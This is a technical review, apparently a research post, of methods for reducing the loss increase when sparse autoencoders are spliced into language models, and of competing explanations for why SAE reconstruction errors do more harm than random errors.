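At layer 6, for L0 values between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Doubling the ordinary SAEs' training data or enlarging their dictionaries did not noticeably improve the results. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, for example about 11 hours at layer 6 instead of just under 5.

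The extra compute can be much higher in other settings. End-to-end training needs two forward passes and a backward pass through the language model, which take about four times the compute of one forward pass. Ordinary training can stop the language model at the layer of interest, which halves the compute for a middle layer, and it can train several SAEs on the same saved activations. For six SAEs at a middle layer, end-to-end training therefore uses about 48 times as much compute to run the language model (4 × 2 × 6). Karvonen (2025) gives this calculation in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* and looks for a way to get the same benefit with less compute.

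### A short fine-tune

Braun and colleagues had found that the directions of their later-layer version were somewhat similar to those of ordinary SAEs, and suggested using ordinary SAEs as starting points. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error for most of the run and changed the objective only for the last 25 million tokens. The new objective is

½ ( ‖x̂ − x‖² + α KL ), with α = ‖x̂ − x‖² / KL

The weight α on the KL divergence was recomputed on every batch so that the two terms of the loss were always equal. (The gradient calculation has to treat α as a constant, since otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out.) The total then has the same value as the squared error had before, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training keeps roughly its old strength. A fixed α would have to be tuned for each case, because the squared error was anywhere from 50 to 1,000 times the KL divergence,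 depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations.

The fine-tune reduced the loss increase by 20% to 50%. Karvonen's main comparison used SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that had about 65,000 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat SAEs trained end to end on the same data, in about half the time. With only 20 active latents, the fine-tuned SAEs did worse and had not converged. A smaller SAE for Pythia-160M, with 80 active latents, also did slightly better after the fine-tune than after full end-to-end training.

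All the SAEs in this comparison were trained on the text in the same order, without shuffling. This is fair to end-to-end training, which cannot shuffle activations, but it may have put ordinary training, which usually benefits from shuffling, at a disadvantage. Karvonen also fine-tuned *SAEBench* SAEs, which had been trained on shuffled activations, and their loss fell as well.

Fine-tuning on the KL divergence alone gave almost the same loss on held-out text but a much larger squared error. Very different reconstructions can therefore produce nearly the same loss, and keeping the squared error in the objective selects one close to the activation.

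### A simple error that ordinary training leaves behind

Much smaller repairs achieve a large part of the same gain. Karvonen put a small linear map after a finished SAE, so that the model received

x̂ + U V x̂

where U and V are narrow matrices, which limits the correction to a few directions. This achieved about 60% of the fine-tune's improvement, and so did a small two-layer network in the same place. Changing the SAE's own weight matrices by updates of rank 2, the smallest he tried, captured more than half. When he added either kind of correction to an SAE that he had already fine-tuned, the loss barely improved further. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share one error source that is easy to correct.

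It isn't obvious what this error is. The unequal sensitivity of different directions can't explain it alone. Suppose the latents stay fixed and the sensitivity matrix G is the same at every token. Then the decoder that minimises the average of eᵀGe has to satisfy

G ( D · mean(f fᵀ) − mean((x − b) fᵀ) ) = 0

The decoder that minimises plain squared error makes the expression in brackets zero, so it satisfies this condition whatever G is. By this calculation, adding a linear map after a well-trained TopK decoder could not reduce the loss. The improvement Karvonen measured must therefore come from something the calculation leaves out. For instance, the sensitivity may be correlated with the latents across tokens, the errors on different tokens may be correlated with each other, or the errors may be too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate. The decoder may also have been imperfectly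 trained, which would leave room for improvement. His experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

A rank-2 correction can hardly add new concepts to a dictionary of 65,000 latents, yet it noticeably lowers the loss. Some of the loss increase from an ordinary SAE therefore reflects how its latents combine into a reconstruction, rather than features missing from the dictionary.

### Adapting the language model

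Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They froze the SAE and fine-tuned the language model around it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices A and B, so the layer computes

W x + A B x

Chen and colleagues trained only A and B, minimising the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE spliced in.

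Chen and colleagues chose which layers to adapt based on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE always has K active latents, so they could put adapters at every layer. The Gemma Scope SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent is active when its value exceeds a learned threshold. Adapters before such an SAE could lower the loss by making more latents active, so Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after it.

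After training on 15 million tokens, the adapters removed 30% to 55% of the loss increase for Gemma Scope SAEs, leaving an increase of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The tests covered models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and a range of layers, dictionary sizes and L0 values. The improvement was largest for small dictionaries, few active latents and large models, perhaps because the loss increase started out larger in those cases. The adapters had not fully converged, so longer training might have removed more.

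Adapting the model was also faster than end-to-end training. On Gemma-2-2B, a TopK SAE with adapters took about 12 hours of total training to reach a loss of 2.57 nats, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, adapting was 2 to 10 times faster, but the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. Chen and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for the end-to-end SAEs, so the speed-up may be smaller in practice. In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

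Adapters on only the layer right after the inserted reconstruction achieved 88% of the improvement from adapters on all later layers, and adapters on a single layer farther away achieved less. Over 15 million held-out tokens, the loss increased on 37%, and most changes in either direction were between 0.01 and 1 nat. The lower average loss therefore comes from many modest improvements that outweigh many modest increases, rather than from large improvements on a few badly predicted tokens.

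**Accuracy after the repair.** Chen and colleagues also ran the models on standard tests, which provide some direct evidence about spliced models that loss figures can't. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent, with a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points.

| Model | Untouched | Spliced | Spliced and adapted | Adapted, no splice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 68.8 |
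| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The splice lowered accuracy by 5.1, 5.8 and 1.2 points, and the adapters restored between a quarter and a third of that. This is a smaller share than the 30% to 55% for the loss, but the shares are imprecise because the restored amounts are so small. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the adapters restored 1.2 to 1.7 points.

The largest gains came from adapting Llama-3.1-8B to several Llama Scope SAEs at once. With SAEs at three layers, the adapters cut the spliced model's loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, which is lower than the loss with a single SAE and no adapters. With seven SAEs, they cut it from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. The adapters were trained with all the SAEs in place, so they may have learned to compensate for the SAEs' combined errors, as Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders did when trained in sequence. Removing some SAEs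 while keeping the adapters would test this. ReSAE also aims to reduce the loss with several dictionaries, but it trains the dictionaries differently from the start.

### Correcting the latent values

An L1 penalty makes latent values too small, so an obvious repair is to scale them back up. For a single latent whose direction has length one and whose true value is a, training minimises

(a − f)² + λ f

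which gives f = a − λ/2 whenever that is positive. Each active value is too small by the same amount, whatever its size. With λ = 2, true values of 2 and 10 become 1 and 9. The single factor that best corrects both is 1.12, which gives 1.12 and 10.10, so the smaller value stays far too low. Adding λ/2 to every active value restores both exactly.

Latents in a real dictionary overlap, so neither correction would be exact. But both take little compute, because finding the best factor or offset for each latent is a least-squares problem on saved activations, and the correction doesn't change which latents are active.

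The possible gain depends on how much the dictionary shrinks its reconstructions. Braun and colleagues' ordinary SAEs, which used an L1 penalty, produced reconstructions averaging 98% of the original length at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, 92% at layer 6 and 91% at layer 10. In 2024, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey reduced shrinkage by fine-tuning SAEs after training, and Gated SAEs later largely prevented it. TopK SAEs, which have no shrinkage of this kind, still improved under Karvonen's fine-tune, so shrinkage can't account for all of the easily corrected error.

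**Inference-time optimisation** goes further by discarding the encoder. It keeps the decoder and, for every activation, searches for the latent values that minimise

‖x − b − D f‖²

with no negative values and at most K nonzero ones. Trying every set of K latents would take far too long, so one uses a shortcut such as matching pursuit. This method picks the direction with the largest inner product with x − b, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the step on the remainder until it has K latents. Done naively, each step costs about as much as running the encoder once, so 50 active latents make encoding about 50 times as expensive. A cheaper option accepts the encoder's choice of latents and solves only for their values. With D_S as the matrix of the chosen directions, the least-squares values are

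f_S = (D_Sᵀ D_S)⁻¹ D_Sᵀ (x − b)

which requires solving a 50 × 50 system of equations per token and setting any negative results to zero or solving again without them.

A better solution to this problem reduces the squared error but can still increase the loss. In the earlier example with sensitivities of 9 and 1 on the first two axes, suppose that x − b is (0, 1) and the only active latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The least-squares value of 0.8 leaves a squared error of 0.36, while a shrunken value of 0.4 leaves 0.52. But the harm, ½eᵀGe, is 1.10 for the least-squares value and 0.49 for the shrunken one, because the larger value adds more error along the sensitive first axis. Rescaled or re-solved latents therefore need their own splice test. Neither Karvonen nor Chen and colleagues included these corrections in their comparisons.

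Choosing latent values that directly minimise the KL divergence would avoid the mismatch. However, the search would use the original model's final prediction, so the latents would contain information from the end of the network as well as from the activation.

### A second dictionary for the error

Rescaling cannot add directions that a dictionary lacks for some kind of text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, froze an existing SAE and trained a small second one on text from one subject area to predict the part of the activation that the first one misses, x − x̂. At inference they add the two outputs. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. It has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing when none of its latents is active.

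They tested this at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, using a first SAE they had trained on educational web text, and at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, using a Llama Scope SAE. The table gives the spliced models' cross-entropy in nats.

| Text | Qwen, first SAE | Qwen, both SAEs | Llama, first SAE | Llama, both SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.935 | 0.767 | 1.208 | 0.995 |
| Russian | 4.716 | 2.060 | 2.538 | 2.411 |
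| United Nations debates | 2.464 | 2.279 | 2.350 | 2.240 |

Koriagin and colleagues describe these figures as changes in cross-entropy, but they look like total losses, since the same column gives 2.385 for Qwen on the kind of text its SAE was trained on. The reported improvements, such as 18% for chemistry on Qwen, are therefore probably percentages of the total loss. The second SAE must have removed a larger share of the loss increase, but calculating that share requires the models' losses without any SAE.

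The largest gain by far was for Russian in Qwen, where the first SAE explained only 45.5% of the variance. The Llama Scope SAE explained 65.7% on the same text, which left much less room for improvement. On general web text, adding any of the second SAEs changed the loss by no more than 0.014 nats.

Training a second SAE took a billion tokens per subject, and using fewer than 100 million could reduce the variance explained on general text by as much as 31%. Fine-tuning the whole first SAE on United Nations text let it explain 85% of the variance on that text, but reduced the variance it explained on general text from 72% to about 52%.

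It is less clear that a separate SAE is better than adding latents to the first one. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 latents to the first SAE and trained only those, the variance explained was similar on the debates and slightly higher on chemistry and Russian, with 3 to 9 more active latents per token. They did not compare the two methods by loss. The extra latents probably account for most of the gain, and training them on the error keeps their number small.

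Boosting repeats this step. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, trained eight SAEs in sequence on general text, each of which encodes and reconstructs the error left by the ones before it. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the eight together explained 99.5% of the variance, against 94.8% for a single SAE with the same total number of latents and comparable sparsity. The gain was smaller on Pythia-160M (99.8% against 98.7%) and on a one-layer model (96.1% against 94.6%). On *SAEBench*'s cross-entropy score, the ensembles did about as well as the single SAEs or better, so the loss did not always improve as clearly as the explained variance.

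The later SAEs take errors as input instead of activations, so both training and encoding have to run one SAE after another. Boosting is related to matching pursuit, but it learns a new dictionary for each step, whereas matching-pursuit SAEs use a single dictionary. Boosting also uses far more latents per token than its first SAE alone. The KL fine-tune and the model adapters leave L0 about the same, so their gains are not comparable with boosting's gain, which comes partly from the extra latents.

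### Whether the repaired model computes in the same way

A plain end-to-end SAE can change the model's later computation even when it increases the loss only slightly. Braun and colleagues compared SAEs with similar loss increases at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. With the end-to-end SAE, the activations at every later layer were much farther from the originals than with the ordinary SAE. The end-to-end SAE's reconstructions were also only 31% as long as the original activations, and at layer 10 the figure was 15%. The loss increase stays small because the model rescales the residual stream, but at 31% of the original length, whatever the later layers add is about three times as large relative to the stream as it normally would be.

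Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different directions. This suggests that many dictionaries can produce the right predictions, and they cannot all consist of the variables the model uses. This is consistent with Lee and Heimersheim's finding that end-to-end latents have a weak effect on the output.

The later-layer term fixed most of these problems. With it, SAEs learned similar directions from different seeds, and their errors in the last layers were close to those of ordinary SAEs. But their reconstructions were still too short, with 56% of the original length at layer 6.

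Some of what these SAEs leave out is unimportant to the model. At layer 10, activations vary most along a direction that mainly distinguishes the first token of a text from the rest. The SAE with the later-layer term reproduced the component along this direction well at the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). When Braun and colleagues replaced the component at the other tokens with its value from another text, the KL divergence was only 0.01 nats. The ordinary SAE represented the component faithfully and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from this direction, while the SAE with the later-layer term had two latents in that region.

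Chen and colleagues ran the corresponding check on adapted models over 500,000 tokens and found that the activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's with the adapters than without them. The adapters therefore don't lower the loss by moving later activations far from the original, but an adapter can bring activations closer to the original through a computation that the original model doesn't perform. Suppose the SAE drops a feature for legal text, and an adapter in the next layer learns to infer it from latents for words such as "plaintiff". The later activations would then move closer to the original, and the loss would fall. A researcher tracing the computation would find that the next layer derives the feature from those words, although in the original model it reads the feature directly from the residual stream.

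Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a changed model is unsuitable for some applications. They argue that, for anyone already using an SAE, combining it with the adapted model is more faithful to the original. This is true of the combination's predictions, but they did not test whether explanations found in the adapted model hold in the original one. Fine-tuning the dictionary avoids part of this problem because the language model stays the same, and experimenters can check any claim about a latent in the original model.

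### Whether the latents stay interpretable

Lowering the loss helps interpretability research only if people can still understand the latents. In automated tests, where one language model describes a latent and another judges or uses the description, scores changed little in most cases. At similar L0, Braun and colleagues found no difference in scores between ordinary SAEs and those trained with the later-layer term. At a similar loss increase, the later-layer SAEs scored higher at layers 2 and 6, where they also used about half as many latents per token. Chen and colleagues' SAE scored 0.832 before they adapted the model and 0.830 afterwards. Koriagin and colleagues' second SAE for chemistry scored 0.75 on one such test, against 0.67 for the first, but they tested the two on different text.

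Fine-tuning had a less consistent effect on how useful the latents were. Karvonen tested fine-tuned SAEs with *SAEBench*. ReLU SAEs became better at classifying text with a few latents and at changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, with some scores improving and others worsening. SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse than ordinary ones on several tests, even though their loss was similar. Karvonen suspected that this was because end-to-end training can't shuffle tokens, but when he fine-tuned on 32 texts at a time instead of two, the scores hardly changed.

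Longer training on the KL divergence alone may make the latents worse. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) includes a side experiment that trained several kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 144 million tokens. Ordinary SAEs with 50 active latents became steadily more interpretable with more data, while those trained on the KL divergence stopped improving at about 72 million tokens. The KL-trained SAEs also got worse at having a latent that tracked each of a set of facts about the user, such as marital status. Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL divergence may be too easy to minimise to teach the SAE much. The training runs were short, but the result favours keeping the squared error in the objective, as Karvonen does.

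## What the extra harm shows about the reconstruction error

Gurnee concluded from his comparison with random errors that SAEs make systematic mistakes, and suggested that they may be missing important parts of what the model represents. His measurements are strong evidence of systematic mistakes, at least in GPT-2 small. There is much weaker evidence that SAEs are missing important parts, which is only one of several possible explanations for the mistakes.

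### The argument step by step

1. At equal length, a dictionary's errors raise the loss more than isotropic random errors do.
2. Errors without any structure would do no more harm than isotropic ones.
3. The dictionary's errors therefore have structure.
4. That structure consists of features that the model uses and the dictionary misses.

The claim about equal length is a measurement, so the objections to it concern how widely it holds. The ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 come from one small model, GPT-2, and Gurnee listed a quirk of that model among the possible causes. At some attention outputs the ratio was close to or below 1.

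The claim about errors without structure depends on what "structure" means. If an unstructured error is equally likely to point in any direction, the claim is true almost by definition. But then the conclusion is only that a dictionary's errors are more likely to point in some directions than others. This isn't surprising, because a dictionary that had learned every feature and got only the latent values slightly wrong would make such errors too.

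If an unstructured error is instead defined as one that follows the spread of real activations, the conclusion is more interesting. But the measurement must then use covariance-matched errors, and with those most of the excess loss in GPT-2 small goes away. The argument looks strong only if the measurement uses isotropic errors while the conclusion relies on the covariance-matched definition.

Errors that do no extra harm can still have a lot of structure. For example, end-to-end SAEs make large errors that avoid the directions the later layers depend on, and these do less harm than random errors.

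The last step is a guess at the best explanation, and it has to compete with other explanations of the same structure.

### What an error can be made of

Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark give a useful breakdown in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions plus a dense part, which could be noise or anything else that has no small set of fixed directions:

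x = Σ wᵢ yᵢ + dense part

If the dictionary has learned only some of these features, and learned those imperfectly, the reconstruction error is

e = introduced error − missing features − dense part

The introduced error is the sum of ŵᵢŷᵢ − wᵢyᵢ over the learned features, where wᵢ and yᵢ are a feature's value and direction, and ŵᵢ and ŷᵢ are the dictionary's versions of them. This error arises when latents are too weak, too strong or slightly misdirected. The missing-feature term is the sum of wᵢyᵢ over the features the dictionary lacks.

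The other explanations concern how an error increases the loss. The error may share the spread of real activations, subtract part of the original activation, line up across tokens or push the activation off its plateau. A missing feature or a wrong latent value could do any of these, so evidence for one explanation doesn't necessarily count against the others.

### Missing features or wrong latents

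A commenter on Gurnee's post proposed that reconstructions lack some features entirely, while the model mostly ignores random noise. Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening and attributed it to the L1 penalty. For example, a mention of Central Park might activate features for the park, the city, the state and the country. The penalty encourages an SAE to drop some of them, although the model might do better with a rough version of all four.

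If missing features cause the loss increase, it should be largest on text rich in those features and shrink when someone adds latents for them. Both happened, the first with SAEs trained on the wrong kind of text and the other with a second dictionary for Russian. But these results show only that missing features raise the loss. To explain why reconstructions do more harm than random errors of the same length, the missing features would also have to affect the later layers more than an average direction does. To explain any excess over covariance-matched errors, they would have to affect those layers more than their variance suggests.

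The commenter who saw the gap as mildly good news for SAEs proposed a test of the opposite view, that the directions are right and the values wrong. The test is to change the values of the active latents slightly, without changing which ones are active, and check whether the decoded change does more harm than a random vector of the same length. The decoded change probably does more harm, since Lee and Heimersheim found that every SAE's latent directions did more harm than isotropic ones, although they used latents that were not active on the text.

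Another test would split each error into two components. Better latent values could remove the component within the span of the active latents' directions. The component orthogonal to that span must come from missing features, wrong directions or the dense part. With 50 active latents in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random vector has only about 6.5% of its squared length within the span. Splicing in each component separately would show how much of the loss comes from wrong values alone.

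On artificial data, where the true features are known, introduced error can be the larger problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a perfect dictionary was possible. In the more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, and all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the TopK SAE found 43%, almost always the most common ones.

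The most common 43% of the features account for nearly 99% of all feature occurrences at those frequencies. Missing features can therefore explain only a small part of the 29% of variance that the TopK SAE failed to reconstruct. Most of its error must have come from choosing the wrong latents, giving them the wrong values or having slightly wrong directions. The share of error due to missing features could be quite different in a real model, because twenty random directions interfere with one another far more in 100 dimensions than in the thousands that a large model has.

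Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while forcing every decoder direction to stay close to its random starting point. These SAEs explained only about 6% less variance than ordinary ones. So a small reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features, and a large one doesn't show which features are missing. Splicing these constrained SAEs into the model would be a good test of the last step of the argument. If the extra harm comes from missing the true features, their errors should raise the loss more than an ordinary SAE's errors of the same length.

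A dictionary can introduce error even when the model's features are ordinary linear ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that simple correlations between such features are enough to make an SAE trained with the wrong L0 learn incorrect features. The gains from rank-2 corrections to already trained dictionaries also suggest that introduced error doesn't require unusual features.

### Subtraction, alignment across tokens and plateaus

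Lee and Heimersheim chose mixture directions as the fairer baseline partly because an SAE's error doesn't necessarily subtract the original activation, though in practice it often does. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope SAE reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. The part of x − x̂ that a linear map can predict had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with x, so about a quarter of its squared length lies along x. Subtracting the activation tends to be especially harmful, so this overlap could account for some of the gap.

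Shortening the whole activation had almost no effect in Gurnee's rescaling control, so under this explanation the harm would have to come from weakening particular features relative to the rest. One could test this by reversing the error, replacing x with x − e instead of x + e. If the reversed error did much less harm, subtraction would be a large part of the problem.

If the gap came only from errors aligning across tokens, it would disappear when only one token has an error. The gap remained in Gurnee's single-token test, so alignment can at most add to it in a full splice.

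The plateau explanation is harder to judge. Giglemiani and colleagues found plateaus around reconstructions, but a plateau around x̂ doesn't show that x̂ is on the same plateau as x. If the SAE dropped the topic of a passage, the reconstruction might lie on the plateau of a passage without that topic. The prediction would then be wrong, even though small changes to x̂ would barely affect it. If the plateau explanation is right, the KL divergence should jump somewhere between x and x̂ at the tokens with large losses.

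### The part of the error that a linear map can predict

Engels and colleagues tried to separate the ingredients of the error in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. They collected about 247,000 activations from the Pile and used 150,000 of them to fit a linear map from each activation to what its reconstruction leaves out:

x − x̂ = (L x + c) + r

The bracketed term is the linear error, and r is the nonlinear error. A linear map can pick out features of x that the dictionary lacks if their directions are nearly at right angles to those of the learned features. Introduced error depends on which latents the encoder activates, so a linear map should be worse at predicting it.

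On the remaining activations, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. It predicted less for dictionaries with more latents or a higher L0. The error's squared length was easier to predict, and a linear function of x explained 70% to 95% of its variance. Token identity, L0, the activation's length and the model's own loss were much worse predictors, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

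At the middle layers, with L0 fixed, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, while the linear error shrank. This fits the idea that the linear error contains the features that larger dictionaries learn. When new SAEs were trained on each kind of error from one dictionary with 16,000 latents, the SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for two kinds of error that are supposed to be fundamentally different.

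Whether the split matches the three ingredients depends on assumptions that one can't check on real activations. Engels and colleagues tested the split on artificial activations by treating an SAE's reconstructions as the data and adding known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense part and the introduced error correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. When they built the data from random directions instead, the method didn't work as expected.

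A linear map can also predict the error when no feature is missing. For example, if the dictionary reproduced every feature at 90% of its value, the error would be a linear function of x. The cosine similarity of 0.5 rules out uniform shrinkage as the whole explanation, but features could shrink by different proportions, with a missing feature being the case of 100% shrinkage.

### What each part does to the loss

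Engels and colleagues measured how each part of the error affects predictions, using SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They added one part back to the reconstruction and spliced the result into the model. Adding back r leaves only the linear error, and adding back L x + c leaves only the nonlinear error. Each part's share of the loss increase was roughly proportional to its size, though the linear error perhaps contributed slightly more than its size would predict.

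The quadratic approximation helps to interpret this. Least squares makes r uncorrelated with x, so if the sensitivity matrix G were the same at every token, the interaction between the two errors would average to zero:

E[ (L x + c)ᵀ G r ] = 0

The KL divergences from the two parts would then add up to the total. Each part's share of the KL divergence would equal its share of the squared length only if the later layers were, on average, equally sensitive to both parts. This is only a rough guide, because G varies between tokens and the experiment measured cross-entropy rather than KL divergence.

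If missing features caused most of the extra harm, the linear part of the error should raise the loss clearly more for its length than the nonlinear part, because it should contain most of those features. At best, the linear part raises the loss slightly more. This counts against missing features as the main cause, although some of them may be in the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues didn't compare either part with a random error of the same length, so the experiment doesn't show which part does more harm than random error.

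The result also suggests that making a dictionary wider at a fixed L0 can't bring the loss increase close to zero, if the nonlinear error stays constant with width and raises the loss in proportion to its size. Choosing latents better doesn't seem to help much either. Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for the best latents and values, reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear error. The encoder is therefore unlikely to cause most of that error, but the decoder's directions could still be wrong.

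**Larger SAEs have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.** Engels and colleagues took pairs of SAEs of different sizes at that layer, all with an L0 of about 60, and predicted the larger one's squared error at each token by multiplying the smaller one's by a constant. This worked well, though less well for pairs further apart in size. They attribute this to most of a large SAE's error being dense or introduced, and to these parts depending more on the token than on the dictionary.

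A simpler explanation may be enough, since an SAE restricted to about 60 latents will badly reconstruct a token with 200 active features at any width. Repeating the test with more latents allowed at the hard tokens would distinguish the two explanations. The finding also concerns the size of the errors, and a large error isn't necessarily harmful. The closest equivalent for the model's predictions is Gurnee's result that the extra harm recurs at the same tokens in other layers.

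*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) later applied the same split to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-9B activations from clinical text only. It reports that these SAEs had smaller errors than Gemma Scope SAEs, and that a linear map predicted less of the error. This supports the view that linear error includes features that a dictionary could learn with better-suited training data. The comparison doesn't test whether any SAE could capture the nonlinear error, or how either part affects the loss.

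### What a probe can recover and what the model can use

The last step of the argument is about features that the model uses. Finding a concept in the error with a linear probe doesn't show that the model uses it, because the model's later layers can't refit their weights as a probe can. Deshpande's work on decoder-preserving SAEs is useful here because he measured both what a probe can find and what the model uses.

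For a batch of activations X, with one token in each row, the predictions of the best regularised linear probe for any target are K times that target, where

K = X (Xᵀ X + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

Here n is the number of tokens and λ is the strength of the regularisation. Deshpande shows that activations and reconstructions have the same K exactly when all the inner products between tokens are the same, meaning the reconstructions are a rotation of the activations. For example, swapping the first two coordinates of every activation leaves K unchanged. A refitted probe would perform just as well after the swap, but the later layers would use each of those coordinates in place of the other, and the predictions could be badly wrong. His training objective therefore keeps the squared error as well.

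The most harmful direction to lose can also differ between squared error, refitted probes and the later layers. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 4 along another, λ is 1, and the later layers have a sensitivity of 0 to the first direction and 1 to the second.

| Cost of dropping the direction | Variance 100, ignored by later layers | Variance 4, used by later layers |
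|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100 | 4 |
| Refitted probes | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Later layers (½ × sensitivity × variance) | 0 | 2 |

Squared error gives the first direction 25 times as much weight as the second, and the probes give the two fairly similar weight, but only the second affects the model's output.

In the experiments on GPT-2 small, the penalty that cut the disagreement between probes by about 11% cut the KL divergence of the splice by only 1% to 2.6%. On the name-completion task, which the untouched model got right 99.7% of the time, the SAEs trained with the penalty scored 0.9 to 2.4 points lower than their ordinary counterparts. These results come from one layer of one small model, but the score was lower in all three pairs of SAEs.

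Engels and colleagues found interpretable latents in an SAE trained on the error, which is evidence that the error contains recoverable information. Their experiments splicing each part of the error into the model are better evidence about the model, because the later layers stay fixed. To show that the absence of a particular feature raises the loss, an experimenter would have to restore only that feature and check that the loss falls more than it does when an equally long random part of the error is restored.

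### The explanations against the evidence

| Explanation of the extra harm | What it predicts | Evidence so far | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary misses features the model uses | Loss is highest on text rich in those features, and adding them lowers it. The linear error does more harm for its length. | The first prediction holds. The linear error does at most slightly more harm. | Supported as a cause of loss, weakened as the main cause of the extra harm |
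| Errors share the spread of real activations | Covariance-matched errors do as much harm | Nearly true in GPT-2 small at layer 6, less so at other layers | Supported in GPT-2 small, untested elsewhere |
| Errors subtract part of the original activation | The reversed error does less harm | Predictable errors point partly against the activation, and removing features is especially harmful | Partly supported, with the reversed error untested |
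| Errors line up across tokens | The gap disappears with an error at one token | The gap stays above a factor of two | Weakened as the main cause |
| Errors leave the activation's plateau | The KL divergence jumps between the activation and its reconstruction | Harm varies widely between tokens | Untested directly |
| The SAE introduces error of its own | Small corrections that add no features lower the loss | Rank-2 corrections do, while a better encoder hardly changes the nonlinear error | Supported as a cause of loss, with its share of the extra harm untested |
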